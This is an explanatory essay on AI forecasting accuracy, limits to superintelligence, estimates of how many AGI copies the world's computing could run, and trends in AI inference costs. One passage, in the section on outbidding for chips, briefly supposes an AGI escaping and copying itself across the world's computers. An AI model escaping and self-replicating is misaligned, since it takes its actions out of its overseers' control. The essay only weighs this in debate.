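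The effects also faded. Up to ten months later, the AI's had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which still left the AI 1.5 points ahead.

### The best possible forecast

The Brier score is a common way to compare forecasters. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over many questions. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

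Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and nothing anyone could find out today would change that figure. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. On average that is

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

Saying 100% would average 0.30, and saying 50% would average 0.25. No forecast does better than 0.21 in the long run. More generally, if the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

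q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Skill can reduce only the second term, because the first is irreducible error. A forecaster who is ten percentage points off on this question scores 0.22 on average, and a perfect forecaster would improve on that score by less than 5%.

That floor depends on the available information. Suppose a private poll has a 60% chance of raising the probability to 90% and a 40% chance of lowering it to 40%. The probability is still 70% before anyone sees the poll, but a forecaster who has seen it scores 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.15 on average. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, saying in their reply to Alexander that irreducible error is not fixed, since better polling leads to better forecasts. They hypothesize that forecasting, unlike chess, takes little computation, so a trained team with simple tools can get almost everything out of the available data.

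A forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that builds forecasting AI, gives some reason to doubt this in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He estimates that a language model does in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. A human team could have found the same documents but would rarely have had the time. If useful facts take that long to find, speed matters in forecasting, much as it did in persuasion.

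Even small gains in accuracy can be worth a lot. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander discusses a study of the prediction markets of 2010, where people bet on future events. The markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for films, which could mean that the models were already near the ceiling. Alexander still thinks there is about a 70% chance of more room for improvement. He points out that the percentages refer to root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared miss), which is easy to misread. If a forecaster gives 50% for every match and then learns that one side in each has a 70% chance, her error falls from 0.50 to 0.46. That is an improvement of only 8%, but she could expect to make 40 pence on every pound she bet on those matches at even odds.

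### AI against the best human forecasters

Until recently, professional human forecasters outperformed AI. Metaculus, a forecasting site, compared its professional forecasters with AI bots in each quarter from mid-2024 to mid-2025. According to the figures in *AI forecasting in 2026*, the bots lost all four comparisons, by 11.3 points in the first and 20.0 in the last, where zero would be a tie. Metaculus (2026) reported that its professionals were still ahead in February and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

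At about the same time, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported Brier scores for questions taken from prediction markets. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records whose forecasts Good Judgment sells, scored roughly 0.039, and the best AI scored 0.059. If the superforecasters' probabilities were exactly right, that gap would mean the AI's were typically off by about 14 percentage points.

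The gap seems to have closed sooner than Metaculus projected. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark, and that one system ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, while other AIs came second and fifth and people third and fourth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

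There are good objections to calling this a victory. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench takes its human baseline from a single exercise in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how those people would have done on later questions. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the point is fair. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that an AI could come close to the top on market questions by copying the current market price, which ForecastBench shows to the forecasters. As of 11 August, none of the benchmark's 527 entries had demonstrably beaten that price, after allowing for the number of entries, and the superforecaster median had not beaten it either. Telling the Future compares the recent tournament successes to exhibition results, and Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* says that the leading AI labs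 have not answered its invitation to hold a proper contest.

So the evidence better supports a tie between AI and the best people than a win for AI. A tie doesn't settle the argument with Narayanan and Kapoor, because AI would reach that level whether it then stopped, as their ceiling implies, or went on to do better. Scores over the next year or two should be much more informative than those of 2026, provided someone tests humans and AI on the same questions at the same time.

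Copying a market's prices can produce good forecasts, but it is less likely to produce profits. The startup FutureSearch had made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with the market, and a developer behind Preseen had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The developer's return was the sixth-best in the history of the exchange, Kalshi, but with so many people betting, some of the best records will be due to luck.

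Other kinds of forecast may have more room for improvement. A government often wants to know how likely something is if it adopts a policy, compared with if it doesn't. Experts who spoke to Alexander for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these conditional questions, and they expected gradual improvement. It is not clear how close superforecasters are to the best possible performance on them.

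### Chaos

Some of the irreducible error in forecasting comes from chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If the error doubles every two days, halving today's measurement error extends a useful forecast by two days, and cutting it a thousandfold extends it by only about twenty. Better measurements extend weather forecasts by even less, because errors about small features such as single clouds grow much faster. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks. Any forecaster, however intelligent, would face the same limit when working from the same satellites and thermometers.

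People can sometimes control things they can't predict. They can't predict where the wind will carry a loose sheet of paper, but they can put it in an envelope and post it. Engineers have even taken advantage of systems' sensitivity to small changes. In the early 1980s NASA sent an old satellite to a comet on very little fuel, by planning small manoeuvres whose effects grew with repeated passes of the Moon. An AI that could not forecast an economy two years ahead might still be good at spotting problems early and correcting them.

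### Complexity and undecidability

Computational complexity is the study of how much computation problems require. One example is finding the shortest route that visits every town on a map and returns home. With 20 towns there are about 60 million billion routes, and each extra town multiplies that number. Nobody knows a method that always finds the shortest route without the amount of computation growing extremely fast as towns are added, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

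This is a worst-case result about the hardest possible maps, so it doesn't show that a superintelligence would be stuck on real ones. Real maps have structure that a good program can use, and a delivery company doesn't need a proof that its route is the shortest. In 2006 researchers found the exact shortest route through 85,900 points in a chip design. For a map of 1.9 million places around the world, the best known route is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one. Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often do well with far less computation than the worst case would require. Similarly, the time needed to work out who wins at chess grows exponentially with the size of the board, but programs easily beat every human on the standard board.

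Worst-case hardness limits performance when someone deliberately chooses a problem that is hard almost every time, as the designers of encryption do. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, and greater intelligence wouldn't make guessing it feasible. An intelligent attacker would instead steal the key or look for a bug in the software. Many supposed limits are also conjectures. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI results includes candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how quickly a computer can solve certain logic puzzles. If one holds up, some problems are easier than most experts thought.

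There are also questions that no computation can settle. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Kurt Gödel had shown a few years earlier that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. As far as anyone knows, these results apply to people too, so they give no reason to expect a plateau at the human level. Nor do they rule out solving most practical cases, since programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop. Genewein and colleagues concede that fundamental limits like these do not help us say whether an ASI could cure ageing.

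### Marginal returns to intelligence

The embodied bottleneck, the time that physical experiments take, also slows work towards many practical goals. Suppose a new medicine takes two years of thinking and eight years of laboratory work and trials. Instant thinking would shorten the total from ten years to eight. Choosing better drug candidates would help more, because about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. An AI that raised the success rate from 10% to 50% would produce five times as many medicines from the same number of trials.

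Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, which learned chess in a few hours. The cars improved through much the same loop of practice and correction, but they took more than two decades because developers could not safely let them practice on public roads while they still drove badly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same difficulty wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people or institutions, from drug testing to economic policy.

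In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed asking how much extra intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. He called this the marginal return to intelligence. Economists similarly ask how much one more worker adds to a farm's harvest when the amount of land is fixed. The factors held constant in Amodei's question include the speed of cells and machines, the available data, chaos, human rules and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for instance, are already very clever, and what they mostly lack is data from bigger accelerators.

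Amodei expected these factors to limit AI most at first, and AI to find ways around some of them over time, for example by running an experiment on cells in a dish that used to need live animals. He guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Amodei sells AI, so he is hardly neutral. Still, his estimate is a speed-up of about ten times, which is far below the most dramatic forecasts but well above a plateau.

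Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, examines those more dramatic forecasts in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). One of them, from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, is that a large population of superhuman AIs would probably invent near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology (machinery that works at the scale of molecules) within a year or two. Epoch AI splits this into two claims. The first, which it finds quite plausible, is that automating AI research would soon produce AIs far better than human experts. The second is that enough such AIs could then build these technologies within a couple of years. The second claim assumes that a shortage of highly skilled workers is the main thing holding the technologies back, and hardly anyone has checked whether that is true.

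Epoch AI proposes that researchers pick one technology, make explicit assumptions about the number, speed and skill of the AIs, and estimate how long those AIs would take to build it. Similar calculations have worked before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket got to space. Epoch AI admits that it picked its examples from the successes. It knows of only one public estimate that starts from explicit assumptions about AI. For that estimate, Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system that robots could build and found that it could double in size within weeks.

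It could be useful to estimate what many human-level AIs could do, even though nobody can model a superintelligence. If a billion AIs, each as good as the top human experts, could build a technology within a few years, then a billion smarter ones surely could too. If the human-level AIs couldn't, the question would be what the extra intelligence would add. The billion is only an assumption, and how many human-level AIs the world's chips could run is a separate dispute.

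## How many copies of an AGI could the world's computers run?

The number of copies comes from a single division:

copies = computing available for inference ÷ computing that one copy needs

Analysts know the world's total computing power to within about a factor of two, because chip makers report their sales. They can only guess how much computing power one copy of an AGI would need, since nobody has built one yet.

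The answer also depends on what counts as one copy. Companies train a model on tens of thousands of chips but, as Epoch AI notes, need only a few dozen to run it. Those chips serve hundreds of conversations at once, and each conversation counts as a copy because it could be doing a different job. Copies may think faster than people, so most estimates count human-speed workers, and a copy that thinks ten times as fast as a person counts as ten. Copies also don't sleep, so each is worth about three people on eight-hour shifts, though not every published total includes this.

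### Tokens, brains and training runs

One way to estimate the number of copies is to divide the rate at which chips can produce text by the rate at which a person does. Both can be measured in tokens, the units language models write in, each about three-quarters of a word. People type about 1.2 tokens a second and read about 5.3. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used 10 tokens a second as a deliberately generous figure for everything a person writes, says and thinks. Forecasters who compared several methods in 2024 started from an estimate that one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, could produce 256 tokens a second from GPT-4. They supposed that a 2030 model would be 100 times larger and run 100 times more slowly, at 2.56 tokens a second per chip. A company with the equivalent of 102 million H100s could then produce 261 million tokens a second, enough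 for 26 million copies at Davidson's rate.

The problem with this method is that tokens don't all represent the same amount of thought. A model that makes needless mistakes and then corrects them might use a thousand tokens for a thought that takes a person one.

A second approach is to estimate how much computing the human brain does. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith based an estimate on synapses, the connections between brain cells. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and an average cell fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals cross synapses each second. If imitating each signal takes 1 to 100 arithmetic operations, the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Carlsmith thought 10<sup>15</sup> would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given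 the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create.

Later estimates of the brain's computation still differ by a factor of ten. One AI researcher prefers 10<sup>14</sup>. Another spent several months on the question, used different sources from Carlsmith's and also ended up near 10<sup>15</sup>, or slightly above. Both think the slow chemistry inside cells adds little to the total. The estimated number of copies therefore also varies by a factor of ten. A real AGI could need far more computation than a brain if its software is inefficient, or less if engineers find better methods than evolution did.

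The training run can also be used to estimate the number of copies, because it indicates the model's size. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token of training text, and a common rule of thumb is to use 20 tokens per parameter. A model with N parameters therefore takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations to train, and about 2N operations to produce each token once trained. Davidson put GPT-4's training at 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which implies 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> parameters and 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token. Chips that did this training in 115 days perform 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. They could produce 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each.

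On this reasoning, the computation needed to train a model rises with the square of its size, but the computation needed to run it rises only in proportion to its size, so the chips used for a training run 100 times larger could run ten times as many copies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed instead that better algorithms would keep the computation per token flat, as they seemed to have done between GPT-3 and GPT-4, judging by prices. For a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, Davidson's assumption gives 30 million copies and Aschenbrenner's gives 3 billion.

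### Published estimates

Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2022 that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the computing that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. This assumes that training takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations and that running a copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, some 2,000 times fewer. If 10<sup>28</sup> operations were enough to train an AGI, the same calculation would give only 3 million copies. So the more computing it takes to create AGI, the more copies there will be at the start.

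Dario Amodei, in the 2024 essay that proposed marginal returns to intelligence, expected that by about 2027 the chips used to train a model could run millions of copies of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. The forecasters who compared methods in 2024 got totals from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of human equivalents, and most of their methods gave results toward the higher end. The average of all their estimates was 2.8 billion, but it deserves little weight, because dropping the ten highest and ten lowest estimates cut it to 61 million.

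In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the AI population could grow about 25-fold each year, because the computing needed to run a model of a given ability falls about 10-fold and the computing available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. At that rate, one million copies would become 625 million in two years.

The estimate of 25-fold annual growth assumes that ability stays fixed and every gain in training goes into cheaper running. The tenfold annual saving is based partly on prices. In late 2022 a million tokens from GPT-3.5 cost $20, and less than three years later a million tokens from a better model cost about $0.04. The theoretical support is weaker, because a footnote in the paper says that halving a language model's running cost takes about four times as much effective training compute. Effective training compute grows about tenfold a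 year, so running costs would fall only about threefold a year and the population would grow about eightfold. The same footnote cites a board-game experiment in which the trade-off was much more favourable. Even with eightfold growth, the number of copies would pass almost any threshold within a few years if ability plateaued.

### A worked example

Analysts count AI chips in H100-equivalents. One H100 can perform 1,979 trillion low-precision operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and a chip that can perform twice as many counts as two H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which 12 to 16 million were probably installed and running. These figures are based on chip specifications, and real performance can be lower, according to Epoch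 AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how fast the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could run Kimi K2.6, a strong open model with a trillion parameters. It reduces the results to match 111 real test runs of the model's predecessor. The chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion with 25,000 tokens, which is typical of coding agents, and 500 million with 128,000. Blackwell chips made up about 40% of the world's supply. If the other 60% performed equally well, which is a generous assumption, the world totals would be 50 billion, 15 billion and 1.25 billion tokens a second.

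| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input each copy works with (tokens) | 128,000 | 25,000 | 8,000 |
| World output with Kimi K2.6 (tokens a second) | 1.25 billion | 15 billion | 50 billion |
| Share of chips running the AGI | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Cost per token, compared with Kimi K2.6 | 10 times | 4 times | Same |
| Tokens a second to match one person | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| **Copies** | **12,500** | **19 million** | **5 billion** |

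The middle column multiplies 15 billion by one half, then divides by 4 and by 100. The 4 is roughly how many times more OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs to run than Kimi. GPT-5.5 sells for 7.5 times Kimi's price, but Epoch AI guesses that about half of that price is margin, while Kimi sells at close to cost. The 100 is the number of tokens each copy produces per second, which comes to 2.9 million in an eight-hour day. In the spring of 2026, Meta's employees were using about 1 million output tokens each per working day, and Apple reportedly let some engineers use up to about 5 million. Those people were still doing much of the work themselves, so 100 may be too low.

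Changing one row at a time shows which assumption matters most. Starting from 19 million:

- The number of tokens needed to match a person moves the answer from 1.9 million to 190 million.
- The length of the input moves it from 1.6 million to 63 million.
- The cost per token moves it from 7.5 million to 75 million.
- The share of chips moves it from about 4 million to 38 million.

The computing needed to do one person's work depends on how many tokens the work takes and how much computing each token takes. Uncertainty about these two numbers produces a thousandfold range in the estimates. The number of chips is far less uncertain. Counting only the chips already installed would lower every total by 20 to 40%.

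The brain method gives a rough check. Twenty million H100-equivalents have a theoretical peak of 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second. If each copy needs 10<sup>15</sup>, all the chips could run 40 million copies and half of them could run 20 million, almost the same as the middle case. The agreement is mostly luck, since Carlsmith's full range gives anywhere from 400,000 to 4 billion copies for all the chips.

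These totals are for chips sold by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year and its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times. At those rates, the middle case would be between 50 and 90 million copies by the end of 2026.

### Long inputs need memory

The input row matters so much because a model stores data about every token it has read and uses all of it to generate each new token. For Kimi K2.6, this data takes up about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens and would take up about 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000. Reading long inputs also takes a lot of compute, since the work of relating each token to the others grows with the square of the length. With 16 times as much input, the chips produce one-fortieth as many tokens.

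An AGI doing a person's job would presumably need a lot of context, such as the files of a large project or the last month's correspondence. But the low case probably overstates the computation this takes, because Epoch AI's calculation assumes the model rereads all 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. An agent that works on one task all day can keep what it has already read in memory and process only what has changed.

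### Competing uses of the same chips

An AGI's owner would also want chips for training and experiments. Epoch AI suggests that, within limits, using ten times more compute for training cuts the inference compute needed for the same output roughly tenfold. Output is then proportional to training compute multiplied by inference compute. If a share q of the chips goes to training and 1 − q to inference, output is proportional to q(1 − q), which is highest when q is one half. This could give companies a reason to split their chips about evenly between training and running models. Training therefore reduces the number of copies now but can increase it later. This would be true even if ability had stopped improving, because the owner could keep training models that were no more capable but needed less compute to run.

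Customers would use another share of the computing power. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* says that OpenAI used them both for research and to serve around a billion people. AGI copies hired by customers would count towards the world total, but their owner could not also use them for AI research. Estimates of "the AGI population" differ partly because some writers count all the copies in the world and others count only those a single company could direct.

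Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to cloud customers, smaller developers and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. OpenAI alone used 10 to 15% of the total.

### Would the owner of an AGI outbid everyone else?

The forecasters who compared methods in 2024 counted only about as many chips as the AGI's training had used. They argued that a company would struggle to get more because its rivals would also be buying chips, and that a government would not run its AGI on machines it did not control.

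One critic thought this badly understated the total. The critic argued that a company whose AGI could do any remote job could turn each hour of rented chip time into a skilled worker's output, so it could outbid any ordinary customer and spend the profits on renting more chips. If two companies had AGIs, they would bid against each other, and the chips would run AGIs whichever company won. The result would be the same if someone stole the model, or if an AGI escaped and copied itself. On this view, the estimate should count nearly all the world's chips, including those in home computers, after a few months in which the AGI runs only on its maker's machines.

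The critic also pointed out that most possible causes of a plateau would not prevent this. If war stopped the production of new chips, or if no one could make the AGI smarter, its owner could still rent more of the existing chips.

Defenders of the lower count replied that the money would take time to arrive. Customers have to decide to hire AGIs, and cloud companies have already promised much of their capacity to others under long contracts. They also argued that an AGI that was only just general would be less likely to escape. They accepted that its owner would get more chips over time, but said it was not obvious how quickly.

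Events in 2026 lend some support to both sides. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter, and Epoch AI reports that the company agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of one data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another. So a fast-growing AI company could rent even a rival's machines. But the two leading companies together had only 15 to 20% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. If their combined share grew by a third each year, it would take about two and a half years to rise from 20% to 40% and five years to reach 80%.

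The argument depends on what a copy costs. Under the xAI deal, an H100-equivalent costs at most $50,000 a year. In the middle case above, one H100-equivalent runs almost two copies, so a copy working day and night would cost at most $27,000 a year. At that price its owner could outbid almost anyone for chips, and AGI would probably spread to most of the world's chips well within ten years. In the low case, a copy needs 160 H100-equivalents and could cost up to $8 million a year. Hardly any employer would pay that, so the system would stay on a small share of chips and would not yet meet the economic definition of AGI.

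### More copies or faster ones

The same chips can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. To produce the next token, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips has to read Kimi K2.6's weights, about 500 gigabytes, from memory. This takes as long for one copy as for hundreds, so running a single copy wastes most of the rack. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* reports that chips in general produce the most when they serve many users at once.

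On Epoch AI's idealised figures for 8,000-token inputs, a rack reaches its highest total output with about 870 copies, each producing about 770 tokens a second. With 8,700 copies, the total is the same and each copy runs at a tenth of the speed. Owners can therefore make each copy proportionally faster by running fewer of them, down to about 870. Cutting the number further to 87 would make each copy only about 1.4 times faster and reduce the rack's total output to a seventh.

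Real machines are slower than this. Fitting the calculation to the test runs gives a delay of about 5 milliseconds per token however few copies are running, which limits each copy to about 200 tokens a second. Adding chips doesn't remove the delay, because each token depends on the one before it and the chips have to exchange results at every step. Having a small model guess several tokens ahead and the large model check the guesses all at once can make writing about three times faster. Chips that keep the whole model in very fast on-chip memory can also be faster.

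If a person's thinking is equivalent to 10 tokens a second, a copy limited to 200 to 600 tokens a second could think 20 to 60 times as fast as a person, which fits Amodei's range. If matching a person takes 100 tokens a second, as in the middle case, the copy would be only two to six times as fast. If it takes 1,000, a copy that thinks in a single sequence would be slower than a person, no matter how many chips were available.

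## Does greater ability cost more computing per task?

Nobody knows how many tokens an AGI would need to do an hour of expert work, partly because its owner could choose how much it reasons before answering. A model can answer a question immediately or write fifty pages of reasoning first, and more reasoning usually produces a better answer. If human-level ability required an enormous amount of reasoning, an AGI could exist for years and still be too expensive for most jobs.

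### Thinking for longer

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first prominent reasoning model. Before it answers, it writes out a chain of thought, in which it can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Each token of this reasoning takes about as much computation as a token of the answer, so a model that writes 30 times as much uses about 30 times as much computation. Developers can also run a model many times on the same problem and keep the best attempt, or split the work among several agents. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that answer questions about data, using several agents multiplied the cost of a task by 1.7 to 4, depending on the kind of model.

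Training is a one-off cost, while inference costs recur with every use. Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model that then answers a trillion questions. Training adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each answer, and doubling the training budget would add another tenth. If generating an answer costs one cent, having the model think 30 times as long adds 29 cents each time. More customers would lower the training cost per answer but wouldn't reduce the 29 cents.

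### Ord's argument

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in a series of essays that AI companies increasingly depend on this recurring kind of spending. His main evidence was a pair of charts, published by OpenAI with o1, that showed the model's scores on AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school pupils. The score rose with the computation used for each answer in one chart, and with the computation used for reinforcement learning in the other.

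On the charts, roughly a hundred times more inference raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, but the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times more training compute. Ord found similar gains from inference in an Anthropic model on another version of AIME, and in several OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles. He checked his estimate for reinforcement learning against a later OpenAI chart, on which 10,000 times more training raised a score from about 26% to 88%.

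Poor returns from reinforcement learning didn't matter much at first, because companies were doing so little of it. If text prediction, the earlier stage of training, uses 1 unit of computation and reinforcement learning uses 0.01, then ten times more reinforcement learning raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1. Another tenfold increase raises it to 2, and the next raises it to 11, 5.5 times as much as before. In July 2025 xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had used as much computation on reinforcement learning as on text prediction when training Grok 4. Ord concluded that companies could get few further gains from reinforcement learning without greatly increasing the total computation used in training.

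He also estimated how much computation reinforcement learning alone would need to produce an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each GPT generation had used about 100 times more computation for text prediction than the one before. Matching one such step takes about 1,000 times more inference. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so it would take about a million times more computation. For Grok 4, that increase would have meant replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five data centres, and using as much electricity as the world does in five years.

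Bigger text-prediction runs were also giving smaller practical gains, in Ord's view, so inference scaling was the main option left. It requires more computing for every use, and Ord thinks of it as giving a model more time rather than more intelligence. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he guessed that the contribution of extra computing to AI progress would roughly halve. He expected only a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+", so the results of 2026 are a weak test of his forecast. He also said a new way of turning computing into ability might appear, since reinforcement learning had arrived as gains from text prediction were shrinking.

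### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this. It agrees that reinforcement learning has helped largely by letting models work productively for longer, and that harder tasks often need more steps, which must be paid for each time. It disagrees with Ord about how well reinforcement learning scales and how long the high costs last.

The evidence on reinforcement learning is thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the computing axis of its charts, so Ord had to infer the scale, and he estimated the slopes from a handful of points. The slope also depends on the training method. In a study that Epoch AI cites, one reinforcement learning algorithm improved more than twice as steeply as another with extra computing, although on much smaller runs than OpenAI's. OpenAI also had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was such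 a small part of its training bill. The figure of 10,000 may therefore reflect how OpenAI trained its models in 2024 more than what is possible.

Once an AI can do a task, the cost of doing it tends to fall quickly. Developers can train a smaller model to imitate the larger one, a technique called distillation. They can also train models to reason more concisely, and newer chips do more computation per dollar. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of performance generally falls five- to tenfold a year. At the upper rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI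 first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

Ord doesn't seem to have answered this post directly, but his comments in Tremlett and Ord from the same month show where he would still disagree. He thinks scores can keep rising partly because companies are spending more on each task, and that a test that ignores cost would not reveal this. Falling prices don't refute that, because although they will make today's best result cheap in a few years, the next improvement could still cost more than this one did when it was new.

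### Cheaper ability and a more expensive frontier

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run AI models on tests from April 2024 to November 2025 by multiplying the tokens each model used by the token prices of the time. The price of matching a score that some model had already reached fell by a factor of about five to ten a year, while the cost of running the best-scoring model rose by a factor of three to eighteen a year.

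The price of a token can fall while the best result gets more expensive. In the paper's example, the token price falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, so the best result costs ten times as much as before.

How much of the progress came from higher spending depends on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctorate-level science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that scores improved about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test constant. Spending made much less difference on AIME and a test of software engineering. This weakens any general claim that recent gains came mostly from longer thinking, though the software sample had only 21 observations.

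A later Epoch AI report, *The Plunging Price of Thought* by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, estimates that the price of a fixed ability falls by about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* gives its most striking example. In spring 2025 OpenAI's o3 needed about 30 cents a question to reach a certain score on GPQA Diamond, and less than eighteen months later GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for $0.0004 a question. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the price falls by about 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new and by 32% two years later. Emberson and Roodman suggest that a company can charge extra for a new ability until its rivals catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins, and the computation needed falls more slowly than the price.

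Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They used models that anyone can download and run, because competition should keep the price of running them close to cost, and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. That left a gain of about threefold per year from better algorithms.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline, but it measures the price per token, while the steeper estimates measure the cost of a completed task. Zhu follows the list prices of hundreds of models, adjusts for ability using their test scores, and estimates that the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a plausible range from 10% to 59%. It did not fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. The cost of a task can still fall when the price per token does not. If a new model has the same price per token but needs a tenth as many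 tokens, the task costs a tenth as much.

An earlier version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, also reported a result for completed tasks. He withdrew that result in November because his data could not distinguish a fall from a rise. The data cover only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman found to be cheapest at some level, so he can't confirm or refute their thirteenfold figure.

Even for a single test, estimates of how fast costs are falling depend heavily on the method. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the cost of a given score on one coding test halved every 2.4 months, 1.4 months or 1 month, depending on the method used to fit a line to the same data. At those rates, the cost would fall about 30-fold, 370-fold or 3,000-fold in a year. The cost of a given score has clearly fallen fast, but forecasts that depend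 on the exact rate deserve little confidence.

### ARC-AGI-1

In each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy, but language models failed at them for years. In December 2024 an early version of o3 scored 87.5%, and Gundlach and colleagues put the cost at about $3,000 a puzzle. The same model scored 75.7% with about 1/172 of the computation, so the last 12 points took nearly all of the computation. François Chollet, who created the test, wrote at the time that a person would solve a puzzle for about $5.

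The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified that by early 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98% at $0.52 a puzzle. In little more than a year, the cost of using AI had fallen nearly 6,000-fold, from about 600 times the cost of a person to about a tenth of it, while the score improved. That is far faster than any of the general trends.

Other abilities probably won't get cheaper this quickly. The $3,000 was a rough estimate, because OpenAI had not yet set a price for the model. The system also made about a thousand attempts at each puzzle, so there was a lot of waste to cut. And ARC-AGI-1 was a famous test with published examples, which gave developers both a reason and a way to train for it. No set of published examples resembles an expert's job that closely.

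### FrontierMath Erdős

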